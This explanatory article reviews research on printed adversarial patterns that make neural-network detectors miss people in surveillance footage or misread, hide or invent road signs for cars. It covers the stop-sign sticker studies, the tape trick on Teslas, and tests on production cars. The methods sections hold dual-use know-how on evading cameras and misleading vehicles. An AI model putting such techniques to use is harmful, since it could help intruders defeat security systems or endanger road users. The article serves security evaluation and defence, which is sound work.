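# Printed markings that fool cameras: the risk to surveillance and self-driving cars

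## How a printed pattern can mislead a computer vision system

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images, such as which objects a picture contains, where they are and what text they carry. Security cameras use it to raise an alarm when somebody walks into a yard at night, cars use it to read speed limits, and police forces use it to read number plates. Nearly all of these systems now use neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers. Engineers train a network by running it on large collections of labelled pictures and adjusting the numbers until its answers match the labels. A trained network can be very accurate on ordinary photographs and still go badly wrong on a picture that somebody has altered to fool it.

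A sticker on a road sign, a poster, a shirt or a printed frame around a number plate can change what a vision system reports. The term *physical marking* covers any cheap printed or painted object of this kind. A physical marking is also an *adversarial pattern* if someone computed its design to make a model err. A strip of tape across a sign is a physical marking but not an adversarial pattern, because nobody computed its design.

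### From pixels to an alarm

A digital camera produces a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers, usually between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. The software works only from these numbers. A *detector* is a model that takes the grid and returns a list of boxes around the objects in it, each with a label such as "person" or "stop sign" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A *classifier* is a simpler model that returns one label for the whole picture. A classifier alone is of little use on a street, because a street scene contains many objects that the software must first locate.

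*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) describes how YOLO v2 ("You Only Look Once"), a widely studied detector, scores possible objects. The network divides the picture into a grid of 19 by 19 cells and proposes five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 boxes per image, nearly all of which surround no particular object. For each box, it outputs the probability that the box contains any object and a separate probability for each of 80 kinds of object. The software multiplies the first probability by the largest of the other 80 to get the box's score, and discards the box if the score is below a fixed *threshold*. It then removes boxes that overlap heavily, so that one pedestrian is not detected several times.

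People set the threshold at different values. YOLO v2 has a default of 0.25, but Eykholt and colleagues used 0.1 in their tests. In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues used 0.5 for two versions of YOLO and 0.75 for two other detectors. With a lower threshold, a detector finds more people but also mistakes more objects, such as coat racks, for people.

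Video adds another stage, in which a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into a path and gives the path an identity. This lets the system treat forty boxes as one person crossing a car park. The installation's rules, which apply only after tracking, determine whether the system alerts the guard, opens the gate or does nothing.

Suppose a man walks up to a warehouse door. The detector draws a box around him and assigns a 0.94 probability that the box contains an object and a 0.90 probability that the object is a person. The product, 0.85, is above the threshold of 0.5, so the software keeps the box, the tracker follows it and the alarm sounds. If he wears a shirt with a printed pattern that halves the first probability to 0.47 and leaves the second unchanged, his score falls to 0.42. The software discards the box, so the tracker receives nothing and the alarm stays silent. The camera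 still records him clearly, and anyone who watches the video later will see him.

The detector would still have reported him if the pattern had lowered his score only to 0.6, or if the threshold had been 0.25, which is below his score of 0.42. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) point out in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* that in some installations the detector also starts the recording, so a missed detection can mean there is no video to review later.

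An intruder usually has to fool a surveillance system in many frames. If the camera takes 30 frames a second and the alarm sounds once the system finds a person in ten of those 30, a printed pattern that works on 60 per cent of frames still leaves twelve detections, enough to set off the alarm. The pattern has to work on at least 70 per cent. For this reason, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) argue in *Seeing isn't Believing* that a practical attack on a detector has to work on most, if not all, frames of a video, and that fooling one or a few proves little.

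### Why a small change can matter so much

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made the field's founding observation in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took pictures that a network labelled correctly and used a computer to search for a tiny change to each one that would make the network label it wrongly. They found one every time, usually too faint to see, and named the altered pictures *adversarial examples*. In one set of assorted photographs, a leading image network of the day labelled every altered copy "ostrich".

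An experiment on handwritten digits showed that the direction of a change to an image matters far more than its size. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a computed change with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still classified 51 per cent of them correctly.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs only school arithmetic. Take a model that multiplies every number in the picture by a weight and adds up the results. Write *x* for the picture, *w* for the weights and *η* for the change somebody makes to the picture:

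$$w^{\top}(x+\eta)=w^{\top}x+w^{\top}\eta$$

The attacker wants to make the last term large without changing any number in the picture by more than a small limit *ε*. The best way is to raise each number with a positive weight by *ε* and lower each number with a negative weight by *ε*. The changes to all *n* numbers then move the score in the same direction, by a total of *εmn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A larger picture has a larger *n*, so the score can move further while the change to each pixel stays just as faint.

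A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the average weight is 0.01 and each number changes by 0.007 in the direction that raises a label's score, the score rises by about 10.5. Under the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, that is enough to raise the label's probability from 1 per cent to 99.7 per cent. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the score by about 0.03.

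Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not simple sums, behave enough like them for the same reasoning to apply. They supported this with a one-step attack based on that reasoning, which made one network misread 89.4 per cent of altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

Nobody has settled whether this is the full explanation. An influential 2019 account holds that networks rely on patterns that predict the right label on ordinary pictures but stop working after small changes. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute the weakness to crowding. A network represents more features than it has room for, so the features overlap, and an attacker can slightly change many irrelevant ones so that their overlaps add up on the one that matters. In their toy models, more crowding made a network easier to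 fool, and training it to resist attacks reduced the crowding. They could test only the second effect in a real image network. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts, finding that networks trained to resist attacks drop exactly the fragile features and so have fewer to represent. This dispute has only modest practical implications for assessing risk. The weakness appears in essentially every neural network, and no agreed theory predicts how badly it will affect a given product.

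A sticker covers a small part of the picture but can change the pixels there a great deal. The effects of these fewer, larger changes add up in the system's calculations in the same way as the effects of slight changes to every pixel.

### Getting a pattern through a printer and a camera

Until 2016 researchers had mostly fed altered images straight into the network as files. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed theirs on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the photographs through a classifier. A large fraction still fooled it, although the team had done nothing to prepare the images for printing. Conditions were favourable, with indoor light and the phone pointed roughly straight at the page. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) used the same print-and-photograph set-up and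 reported the opposite result for unprepared images. Printing distorted the faint changes so much that the classifier labelled the images correctly, and only images computed to allow for the printer and camera kept their effect. The two teams used different phones, among other things, and a pattern whose success depends on such details is of limited use to an attacker.

It is much harder to fool a camera with a printed pattern on a road than in an office. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) describe the obstacles in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. The distance and angle between camera and sign change continuously as the car approaches. Light and weather change, and dirt settles on the lens or the sign. The attacker can alter the sign's surface but not its background. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and a camera may not register very faint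 changes. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, still report that viewing angle, lighting and weather can greatly weaken a pattern.

The standard answer is a method called *expectation over transformation*, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Instead of computing a pattern that works in one picture, the attacker computes one that works on average over many simulated views. For somebody who wants to hide an object from a detector, it comes to this:

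$$p^{*}=\arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t}\big[\,s\big(A(x,p,t)\big)\,\big]$$

Here *p* is a candidate pattern, *x* is a photograph of a scene, and *t* is a randomly chosen set of viewing conditions: distance, rotation, brightness and camera noise. *A* places the pattern in the photograph as it would look under those conditions, and *s* is the confidence score the detector then gives the object. 𝔼 is the average over all the scenes and conditions, and "arg min" means the pattern for which that average is lowest.

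The averaging matters because a pattern tuned to a single view tends to exploit chance details in the exact pixel values, which disappear when the camera moves. Across ten views, one pattern might lower the score to 0.05 from straight ahead but leave it at 0.85 in the other nine, for an average of 0.77. Another might lower it to 0.40 in all ten. The second pattern is better under the formula, and with a threshold of 0.5 it hides the object in every view, while the first hides it in only one.

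Athalye and colleagues tried to make a classifier report a chosen wrong label, rather than a low score, and tested this on solid objects. They 3D-printed a toy turtle with a computed surface pattern and photographed it 100 times from many angles. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, something else wrong in 16, and a turtle in 2. A baseball treated the same way was less effective, with the classifier reporting the intended label, "espresso", in 59 of 100 photographs.

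With this method, the wider the range of conditions a pattern has to survive, the larger the change to the object has to be. This largely explains why patterns meant for the street tend to be conspicuous. The simulated views also only approximate real ones. Eykholt and colleagues thought the simulations missed real physical effects, so they added photographs of actual signs taken at different distances and angles.

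### What the attacker knows and wants

To solve that formula efficiently, an attacker needs access to the model itself to work out how each pixel affects the score. In a *white-box* attack the attacker has full access to the model's internal numbers, while in a *black-box* attack the attacker has no such access, as is usually the case with commercial cameras.

An attacker who lacks the real model can design a pattern on a stand-in, called a *surrogate model*. This method is older than the research on printed patterns. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first presented in 2013) studied software that screens PDF files for malicious code. They assumed an attacker who gathers similar data, trains an imitation of the real model and attacks the imitation. In practice, the surrogate can also be a public model that does the same job. *Transfer*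 is the ability of a pattern designed on the surrogate to mislead a different model. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) counts this as transfer even where the two models differ in both structure and training data.

Patterns designed to fool one network can also fool others, but this transfer is very uneven. When Szegedy and colleagues fed images designed to fool one digit-reading network to another, the second network's error rate ranged from 2 to 87 per cent, depending on the pair. Eykholt and colleagues designed a stop-sign poster to fool YOLO v2 and tested it on Faster R-CNN, a detector built quite differently. Faster R-CNN missed the sign in 85.9 per cent of video frames in the laboratory and 40.2 per cent outdoors. Zhao and colleagues reported higher success rates against detectors they had not designed their patterns for, up to 90 per cent indoors and 72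 per cent outdoors. Designing a pattern against several models at once improves transfer. Zhu and colleagues do this, and they describe limited transfer as a main weakness of earlier attacks.

Attackers also differ in what they want the system to get wrong. A *hiding attack* makes it miss a real object, such as a person in a yard. An *appearing attack* makes it report an object that isn't there, such as a stop sign on an empty road. These terms come from Zhao and colleagues; other researchers use "disappearance" and "creation". A hiding attack has to keep the score low in every box that might detect the object, in nearly every frame. An appearing attack may need only one high-scoring box if the system acts quickly on what it detects.

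The usual measure for both is the *attack success rate*, the share of trials, or of video frames, in which the marking has the intended effect. The two versions are easy to confuse. A pattern that works on 85 per cent of frames does not necessarily get past the camera in 85 per cent of attempts. It might succeed nearly every time against the warehouse's ten-frame rule and never against a stricter one.

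### Computed patterns and plain obstruction

Mud on a number plate, tape over a digit or a bag over a sign can defeat a camera more simply than a computed pattern, by removing information. These methods need no model, surrogate or printer, and they don't have to transfer between systems, because no plate reader can read a covered plate. Their drawback is that people notice, or at least can see, what has happened. A computed pattern leaves the object in plain view and recognisable to a passer-by, but pushes the model's score the wrong way.

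*Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) gave the clearest early demonstration. The team computed a small, garish sticker, or patch, to work in any scene, without requiring that the change to the image be faint. A classifier labelled a picture of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence, but "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence once the patch was placed beside the banana. An ordinary picture of a toaster, inserted at the same sizes, was far less effective, so the patch did not work merely by resembling a toaster. Brown and colleagues think it works because the classifier must give each picture a single label, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. When they tested the printed patch on a phone app whose model they did not know, it worked only when it filled a large part of the image.

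Tests of printed patches should routinely include a plain patch as a control, because anything stuck on an object covers part of it and may lower the detector's score for that reason alone. Zhu and colleagues included plain patches in their 2026 tests on three detectors. They measured mean average precision, a combined score from 0 to 100 for finding objects and labelling them correctly, so a lower score means a more damaging patch.

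| Patch placed on the objects | Average grade of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 56.3 |
| Plain grey | 54.2 |
| Plain white | 50.5 |
| Strongest earlier computed patch | 32.1 |
| Zhu and colleagues' computed patch | 28.3 |

A patch of noise looks more like an adversarial pattern than a grey square does, but it did slightly less damage. The computed pattern did about 22 points more damage than a plain white square. The patches were added to the images digitally, which favors computed patterns because printing degrades them much more than it degrades a white square. If an experiment reports a success rate for a printed pattern but not for a blank one of the same size, we can't tell whether the computation made any difference.

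### The stickered stop sign

In the best-known experiment in this area, reported in 2017, Eykholt and colleagues put a few black and white stickers that could pass for graffiti on an ordinary American stop sign. A road-sign classifier then read it as "Speed Limit 45" in all their laboratory photographs and in 84.8 per cent of the video frames they sampled while driving towards it at up to 20 miles an hour. Without the stickers, the classifier read the sign correctly each time.

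The idea deserves its fame more than the figures do. The team had built the classifier themselves, it distinguished 17 kinds of sign, and the attack was white-box. They also cropped every image to the sign by hand before classification. With looser, partly random cropping, the share of images classified as the intended wrong sign fell to an average of 70 per cent. Some of the successes were narrow. In one close-up photograph, counted as a full success, the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" a probability of 0.39 and "Stop" 0.30.

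Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, challenged the use of cropped images. They ran the same images and videos through two off-the-shelf detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and both found the stickered signs about as well as clean ones. They argued that neat cropping removes most of the effect of distance and slant, which a real system has to handle. A detector has to place its own box around the sign and never does so quite accurately, so the pattern's position and scale within the box keep changing. They concluded that there was no evidence yet of a physical pattern that could fool a detector.

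That held for a few months. Eykholt and colleagues then redesigned the attack for detectors by adding changes of size and position to the simulated views, which removed the need for cropping. Their stickers hid the stop sign from YOLO v2 in 85 per cent of frames indoors and 63.5 per cent outdoors, at distances up to 30 feet, even with the detection threshold at 0.1, a low setting that makes a sign harder to hide. Lu and colleagues were right about the 2017 stickers and right that detectors are harder to fool, but an attack designed for detectors could still succeed. A drop in success outdoors is typical of the literature. Eykholt and colleagues left open the question of moving vehicles, and tests on cars on sale came later.

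### From marking to harm

The stop-sign experiments measured a model's output frame by frame, so their successes were *model-level*. *System-level* success means that the whole product did the wrong thing, such as a car failing to brake or an alarm failing to sound. For a sticker to injure someone, it must cause a model error, the error must make the system behave wrongly, and that behaviour must lead to harm.

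Stickers on a stop sign may not cause a crash even if they make the detector miss the sign in most frames. The car may still stop because the detector found the sign in enough of the remaining frames, because its map has a stop line at that junction, or because the driver brakes. If the car does not stop, the crossing road may be empty. If the stickers fooled the detector in half of attempts, the car failed to stop in half of those cases, and harm followed in half of those, one attempt in eight would end in harm. A laboratory figure for how often the detector is fooled does not measure how often the car then fails to stop or how often that leads to harm.

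The chain of events can also be shorter than it looks when a system acts on a single frame or no person checks the result. An error that counts for little in a frame-by-frame test may also do more damage than a more obvious one. Dela Cruz and colleagues give the example of a tracker that attaches one person's path to another person's identity and carries the mistake forward, so the system follows the wrong person even though the detector missed nobody.

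## Traffic signs: when a fooled model becomes a fooled car

Researchers can follow a marking most of the way along that chain with road signs, because anybody can rent a car that reads them. A car with *traffic sign recognition* reads road signs by camera and shows them to the driver or acts on them. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, checked the websites and manuals of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States and found the function in at least 13. For 12 of the 13, those documents mention a camera but no map or other sensor that could correct it.

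### What a car does with the sign it reads

The simplest sign-recognition systems show a small picture of the sign on the dashboard. If the picture is missing, a driver who has seen the real sign loses nothing. A recognition error is more serious when the car passes the reading to software that controls its speed.

The best-known case is *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), by the security company McAfee. Its researchers tested two Teslas built in 2016, a Model S and a Model X. They began by reproducing published attacks on sign classifiers, but eventually needed only a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign to make the car's camera read it as 85 mph. According to The Next Web's *Some Teslas have been tricked into speeding by tape* (2020), the cruise control then accelerated towards that speed until the driver braked.

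Fortune (2020) reported that the trick worked only if the driver switched on the assistance function in a particular sequence around the altered sign. Povolny, one of the McAfee researchers, thought it "quite improbable" that anyone would try this on the road before cars became truly autonomous. Mobileye, which made the camera, had its system in more than 40 million vehicles at the time, but McAfee showed the acceleration only on these two Teslas.

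The EU has required *intelligent speed assistance* in newly approved car models since July 2022 and in all new cars since July 2024, under Regulation (EU) 2019/2144. The system works out the speed limit from a camera, a map or both. When the driver exceeds the limit, the car responds with a sound, a vibration, a push from the accelerator pedal or a gentle cut in power, depending on the manufacturer. The driver can override the system or switch it off until the next start.

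A car of this kind that misreads a 90 km/h limit as 30 will warn its driver needlessly or slow down gently. If it misreads 30 as 90, it does not warn a driver who is speeding, but it does not speed up by itself. The Teslas sped up because their cruise control adopted the misread limit.

### The quarrel over stop signs

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued that the changing distance between a moving car and a sign would by itself defeat printed patterns. They computed patterns to fool the detector YOLO, printed the altered stop signs on office paper and photographed them from half a metre and from a metre and a half. At half a metre, the strongest pattern cut the detection rate from 65 per cent to 29. At a metre and a half it made almost no difference, with YOLO detecting 27 per cent of the altered signs and 28 per cent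 of the clean ones. The team thought adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity if nobody could build a pattern that worked from most viewpoints.

Lu and colleagues had tested only patterns that were not designed to work at different distances. Five months later Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, built physical signs that did fool detectors, but only with large alterations to the signs. Eykholt and colleagues also made stickers that caused a detector to detect stop signs where there were none.

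The point about distance held up better than the claim that there was no need to worry. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested it with detectors as part of a full self-driving system. They took the strongest published stop-sign attacks on four detectors, printed the signs at full size and filmed them at the roadside from the driving line, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. Then they drove a simulated car towards a simulated stop sign. In each distance range, the simulation randomly dropped the car's detections at the rate the real detector had missed the filmed sign. The simulated car used the kinds of tracker, route planner and speed controller found in real driving systems.

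The attacks hid the sign in about 45 per cent of frames on average, but the car never crossed the stop line in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The tracker explains most of this. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Under the attack that Zhao and colleagues designed against YOLO v3, the detector still found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, so the tracker still had a stop sign recorded when the car needed to brake. The attack worked better at longer distances, but this made no difference because the car did not need to brake yet.

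Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks to work where the car is near enough to detect a clean sign but still far enough away to stop. The car now ran the sign in about 70 per cent of runs. Against YOLO v5, the redesigned pattern's success rate rose with speed, from 10 per cent of runs at 25 mph to 80 per cent at 30 and 100 per cent at 35. A faster car has to decide from farther away, where the sign fills fewer pixels. Speed also causes problems for *AdROD*, a defence for detectors. *AdROD* (2026) reports that at higher speeds a simulated car gets fewer frames of the sign, so the defence starts later and uses up braking distance.

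These were white-box attacks, and the simulated car's tracker dropped signs quickly, after 5, 6 or 40 consecutive missed frames depending on the settings. The pedestrian results from the same simulation were worse. Shirts with a published pattern led to a collision in 47 per cent of runs before any redesign and 82 per cent afterwards, so the mild first result for stop signs does not apply to everything a car must detect.

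The 2023 measurements also show how averages over frames can mislead. RP2, the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, had the highest score, 71.2 per cent against YOLO v2. That figure averages nine distance bands, and most of it came from the five farthest, where YOLO v2 missed the sign in every frame with or without stickers. In the four nearer bands, it missed the stickered sign in 35 per cent of frames on average and the clean sign in 24 per cent.

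A blank control can help show how much of a patch's effect comes from covering the sign rather than from the printed pattern. In *Physical Evaluation of Naturalistic Adversarial Patches for Camera-Based Traffic-Sign Detection* (2026), D'Urso, Sakib and colleagues mounted printed patches on a stop sign in front of a stationary model car. At 30 centimetres, the car's detector gave the clean sign a confidence of 0.78. Large computed patches lowered it by 0.32 to 0.36, while a plain white square lowered it by 0.27 and a black one by 0.23. At 60 centimetres, the large black square lowered confidence more than any of the three computed patches of that size.

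In *REAP* (2023), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues tested adversarial patches on 14,651 real signs in street photographs from around the world. They added the patches digitally, fitting each one to the angle and lighting of its sign, and checked the method against photographs of 44 signs with real printed patches. A clearly visible patch, computed with full knowledge of the detector, fooled undefended models on less than 28 per cent of signs. Researchers often test instead on a computer-drawn sign pasted into a scene, which inflates the results. On a version of the REAP benchmark that sorts signs by shape, a small patch fooled the detector Faster R-CNN on 73 per cent of drawn signs and 39 per cent of photographed ones. Lighting accounted for more of the difference than viewing angle did.

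Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may threaten road signs less than people had believed. That holds for the small patches, but with patches about as large as those in the well-known stop-sign experiments, the three undefended detectors missed between 50 and 73 per cent of signs, compared with 4 to 19 per cent with no patch. The team responds that patches this large are easy to notice, which might help a driver but not a car with nobody watching the road.

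Researchers still publish figures for models tested on their own. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 90 per cent for stickers designed to fool sign classifiers. In a test reported in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), four ordinary classifiers were right in only 6 of 16 photographs of a real 35 mph sign with printed strips on it. The farthest photograph was taken from 4.6 metres away, which a car doing 35 mph covers in 0.3 seconds. The car should have read the sign well before getting that close.

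### Four cars on a car-park roof

Before 2024, Wang, Xie and colleagues could find only two academic teams that had tried printed sign attacks on a commercially sold car. Each team tested one model, and one team did not name it. Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They listed five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they used. Car 1 recognised stop signs, Car 2 recognised stop signs and speed limits, and Cars 3 and 4 recognised only speed limits, giving five pairs of car and sign.

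The team tested three published hiding attacks: RP2, the method of Zhao and colleagues (SIB), and one that Jia, Lu and colleagues published in 2022 (FTE). None of the original teams had released code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. On laboratory models, their versions did about as well as the originals or better. They computed each pattern on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. With three attacks, two surrogates and five car-and-sign pairs, they had 30 combinations and ran each three times.

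The researchers worked on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons and placed the signs as American traffic law requires. Each run began about 50 metres away, and the car approached at 5 mph, the roof's speed limit. An attack counted as a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it. That is before the car reaches a stop sign but after it passes a speed limit sign, because these cars show a new limit only once it applies.

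All four cars recognised every clean sign. The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both against Car 2's stop-sign function, it worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the original papers had reported for transfer from one laboratory model to another.

Even the attacks' laboratory ranking did not hold in these tests. FTE had the best transfer rate in its original paper, 89.8 per cent, and had fooled a commercial car in its inventors' test, but it failed against all four cars here. RP2 had the worst, 18.9 per cent, but produced one of the two successes. The low average is also little comfort to car buyers, because a Car 2 driver who relied on the display would have missed the stop sign every time. Wang and colleagues reported the results to all the manufacturers.

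The test was small. Three runs per combination took over two hours per car, and the team estimated that thirty would take at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed completely. The team did no runs at night or in rain. The signs were temporary, so no map could have included them to help the cars. This makes the attacks' failures more impressive, but the test shows nothing about cars that use maps.

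The speed matters most, because driving slowly made it easier for the cars to recognise a sign. At 5 mph a car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, and at 30 mph it takes less than four. On the roof, the cameras had about six times as long to recognise a sign despite the stickers as they would have on an ordinary street.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results extend to at least 33.2 per cent of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. "At least" is too strong, because they count every car that all five candidate brands sold, based on results from one model from each of four brands.

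### Signs that the car remembers

While investigating why the attacks did so badly, the team found that some of the cars store signs in memory by location. They parked each car, showed it a clean sign for one to three seconds and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds they drove past the spot where it had stood. Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved every time as though the sign were still there, and cleared it from memory only after passing the spot. Wang and colleagues call this *spatial memorisation*. An ordinary tracker drops an object within about three seconds after the camera stops detecting it. Car 1 showed no spatial memorisation at any of the intervals.

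Such a memory widens the gap between hiding and appearing attacks, because a single detection anywhere on the approach is enough to store a sign, real or false. Wang and colleagues turned this into two measures, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

$$\text{SysHA}=\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,\frac{d}{nvt}}\qquad\qquad \text{SysAA}=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

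Here *d* is the distance from which the model normally detects a clean sign. The tester divides that distance into *n* equal segments, and *f*ᵢ is the share of frames in segment *i* in which the attack works. The car's speed is *v*, and *t* is the minimum time it must detect a sign to memorise it. The car travels *vt* metres in that time, so it has *d*/(*vt*) chances to memorise the sign. Dividing by *n* gives the number of chances in each segment. The symbol ∏ means the product of the terms for all the segments.

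Suppose a car can detect a sign from 30 metres, travels at 10 metres a second and has a memorisation time of one second. With three segments, the exponent is 30/(3 × 10 × 1) = 1, so the car spends one memorisation period in each segment. If the attack works in 90 per cent of frames in two segments and 50 per cent in the third, its average success rate is 0.77. For a hiding attack, SysHA is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405, so the attack is more likely to fail than succeed. For an appearing attack with the same rates, SysAA is 1 − (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.995, so the attack is almost certain to make the car detect a sign that isn't there.

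If the success rate at each chance is the same for both measures, SysAA can never be lower than SysHA, because SysHA requires the attack to work every time while SysAA requires it to work only once. For an attack that works half the time on a car that has five chances to read the sign, SysHA is 3 per cent and SysAA is 97 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then photographed printed stop signs outdoors at distances up to 30 metres and recalculated the results of the three hiding attacks. The first pair of columns shows results when the attacker knows the model, and the second pair shows averages over six models the attacker does not know.

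| Attack | Frames hidden, known model | SysHA, known model | Frames hidden, unknown models | SysHA, unknown models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2's performance collapses because it hid the sign in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres, and the car needs to detect the sign only once. FTE is similarly weak between 15 and 20 metres, where it hid the sign in 3.1 per cent of frames. The RP2 figures by distance are identical to those in the 2023 simulation, in which YOLO v2 also missed signs without stickers beyond 20 metres, so even the 56.8 per cent includes some failures that the stickers did not cause.

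For appearing attacks, the correction goes the other way. Zhao and colleagues' false stop sign fooled far fewer frames than their hiding attack, yet its SysAA was 87.6 per cent against a known model and 64.2 per cent against unknown ones. Wang and colleagues also tested a refinement that Zhao and colleagues had designed to make false signs work over a wider range of distances. It raised the share of frames fooled by about 22 per cent but SysAA only from 98.2 to 100 per cent, so it would make little difference against a car with a memory.

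### Where the formulas mislead

Multiplying the segments' success rates together is correct only if the segments are independent, meaning that success in one makes success in the next neither more nor less likely. This is doubtful because the print, the sun and the car's model stay the same throughout an approach. If the attack works at 25 metres, it will probably also work at 15 metres on the same pass.

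In the worked example, if success in the three segments is as closely correlated as their rates allow, a hiding attack succeeds whenever it succeeds in the weakest segment, which is 50 per cent of the time instead of 40.5. An appearing attack succeeds whenever it succeeds in the strongest segment, which is 90 per cent of the time instead of 99.5. Positive correlation therefore makes it easier to hide a sign and harder to make a false one appear, but it cannot make hiding more likely to succeed than appearing.

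The rooftop results suggest that the correlation is strong, because each of the 30 combinations had the same outcome in all three runs. If each run had independently had a 12.6 per cent chance of success, the average SysHA against unknown models, the probability of this happening would be about six in a million. On a given afternoon, the match between pattern and car seems to determine the outcome almost entirely, and the formula's chain of separate chances describes it badly.

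The memorisation time *t* affects the result even more than correlation does. The parking test showed only that one second is enough; the true figure might be a few frames. In the worked example, cutting *t* from one second to half a second lowers SysHA from 0.405 to 0.16, and cutting it to a quarter of a second lowers SysHA to 0.03. Wang and colleagues dealt with this by averaging over every value of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second and over three speeds. The published percentages are therefore good for ranking attacks, but I would not read them as the odds that a particular sign disappears from a particular dashboard.

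Memory cannot be the whole reason the attacks failed on real cars. Car 1 has no lasting memory of signs, yet it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function. The only car that any attack fooled was Car 2, which does have such a memory. Patterns designed on YOLO v5 or Faster R-CNN may not transfer well to whatever models the manufacturers use.

### Signs that are not there

If remembering signs makes real ones hard to hide and false ones easy to invent, the attacks to worry about are those that make a false sign appear, and the newest results point the same way. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called DiffSign. It steers an image generator, a program that draws pictures from written descriptions, towards pictures that a detector takes for a particular sign and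 a person takes for an advertisement or graffiti.

Older attacks that make a detector see a sign that isn't there often work poorly on other models. In a digital test on eight detectors, the false stop sign of Zhao and colleagues fooled the model it was designed to fool 98.6 per cent of the time and most of the others less than 5 per cent. DiffSign's average success rate across the eight was 82.7 per cent. When its signs were printed and filmed outdoors, they worked in 83.3 per cent of frames overall, but the success rate of its false stop sign fell from 85.4 per cent in sunshine to 47.8 per cent at night.

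Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars from leading brands past printed patterns on a sunny afternoon. The patterns imitated a 5 km/h speed limit for one car and a "Children Crossing" sign for the other, and stood either straight ahead or off to the side. The cars made ten passes in each set-up while an experimenter in the back seat watched the displays. Between passes, the team moved the car away to clear its memory. The false sign appeared on the display in 97 per cent of passes.

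This figure is far higher than the 6.67 per cent for hiding attacks, and a car's memory for signs would lead one to expect a difference in that direction. But it comes from only two cars, two kinds of sign and a few dozen passes. Ten successes out of ten would turn up one time in twenty even if the true rate were only 74 per cent. The two tests also used different attacks, cars and researchers, so nobody can say how much of the gap is due to memory.

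Of 121 participants shown various images, only 21 per cent took the DiffSign pattern for a real sign, which is what an attacker would want. About 41 per cent thought the image likely to appear in daily life, compared with 12 to 18 per cent for the noisier patterns of earlier attacks, but most participants still found something odd about it.

### What a false sign can do in traffic

In both tests on production cars, an attack succeeded if a picture was missing from the car's display or wrongly appeared on it. Ma and colleagues did not test whether either car would slow down. Instead, they used a simulated self-driving car, which stopped unnecessarily for the DiffSign stop sign in all ten runs but never for three earlier kinds of false stop sign.

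One of the three that failed was Zhao and colleagues' false sign, which SysAA scores at 87.6 per cent against a known model. The detector recognised it only from about 15 metres, too late for the simulated car to react, but recognised DiffSign from 30 metres. SysAA counts a detection anywhere on the approach as a success. That is reasonable for a speed limit, which takes effect after the car has passed the sign, but a stop sign detected at the last moment may not make the car brake.

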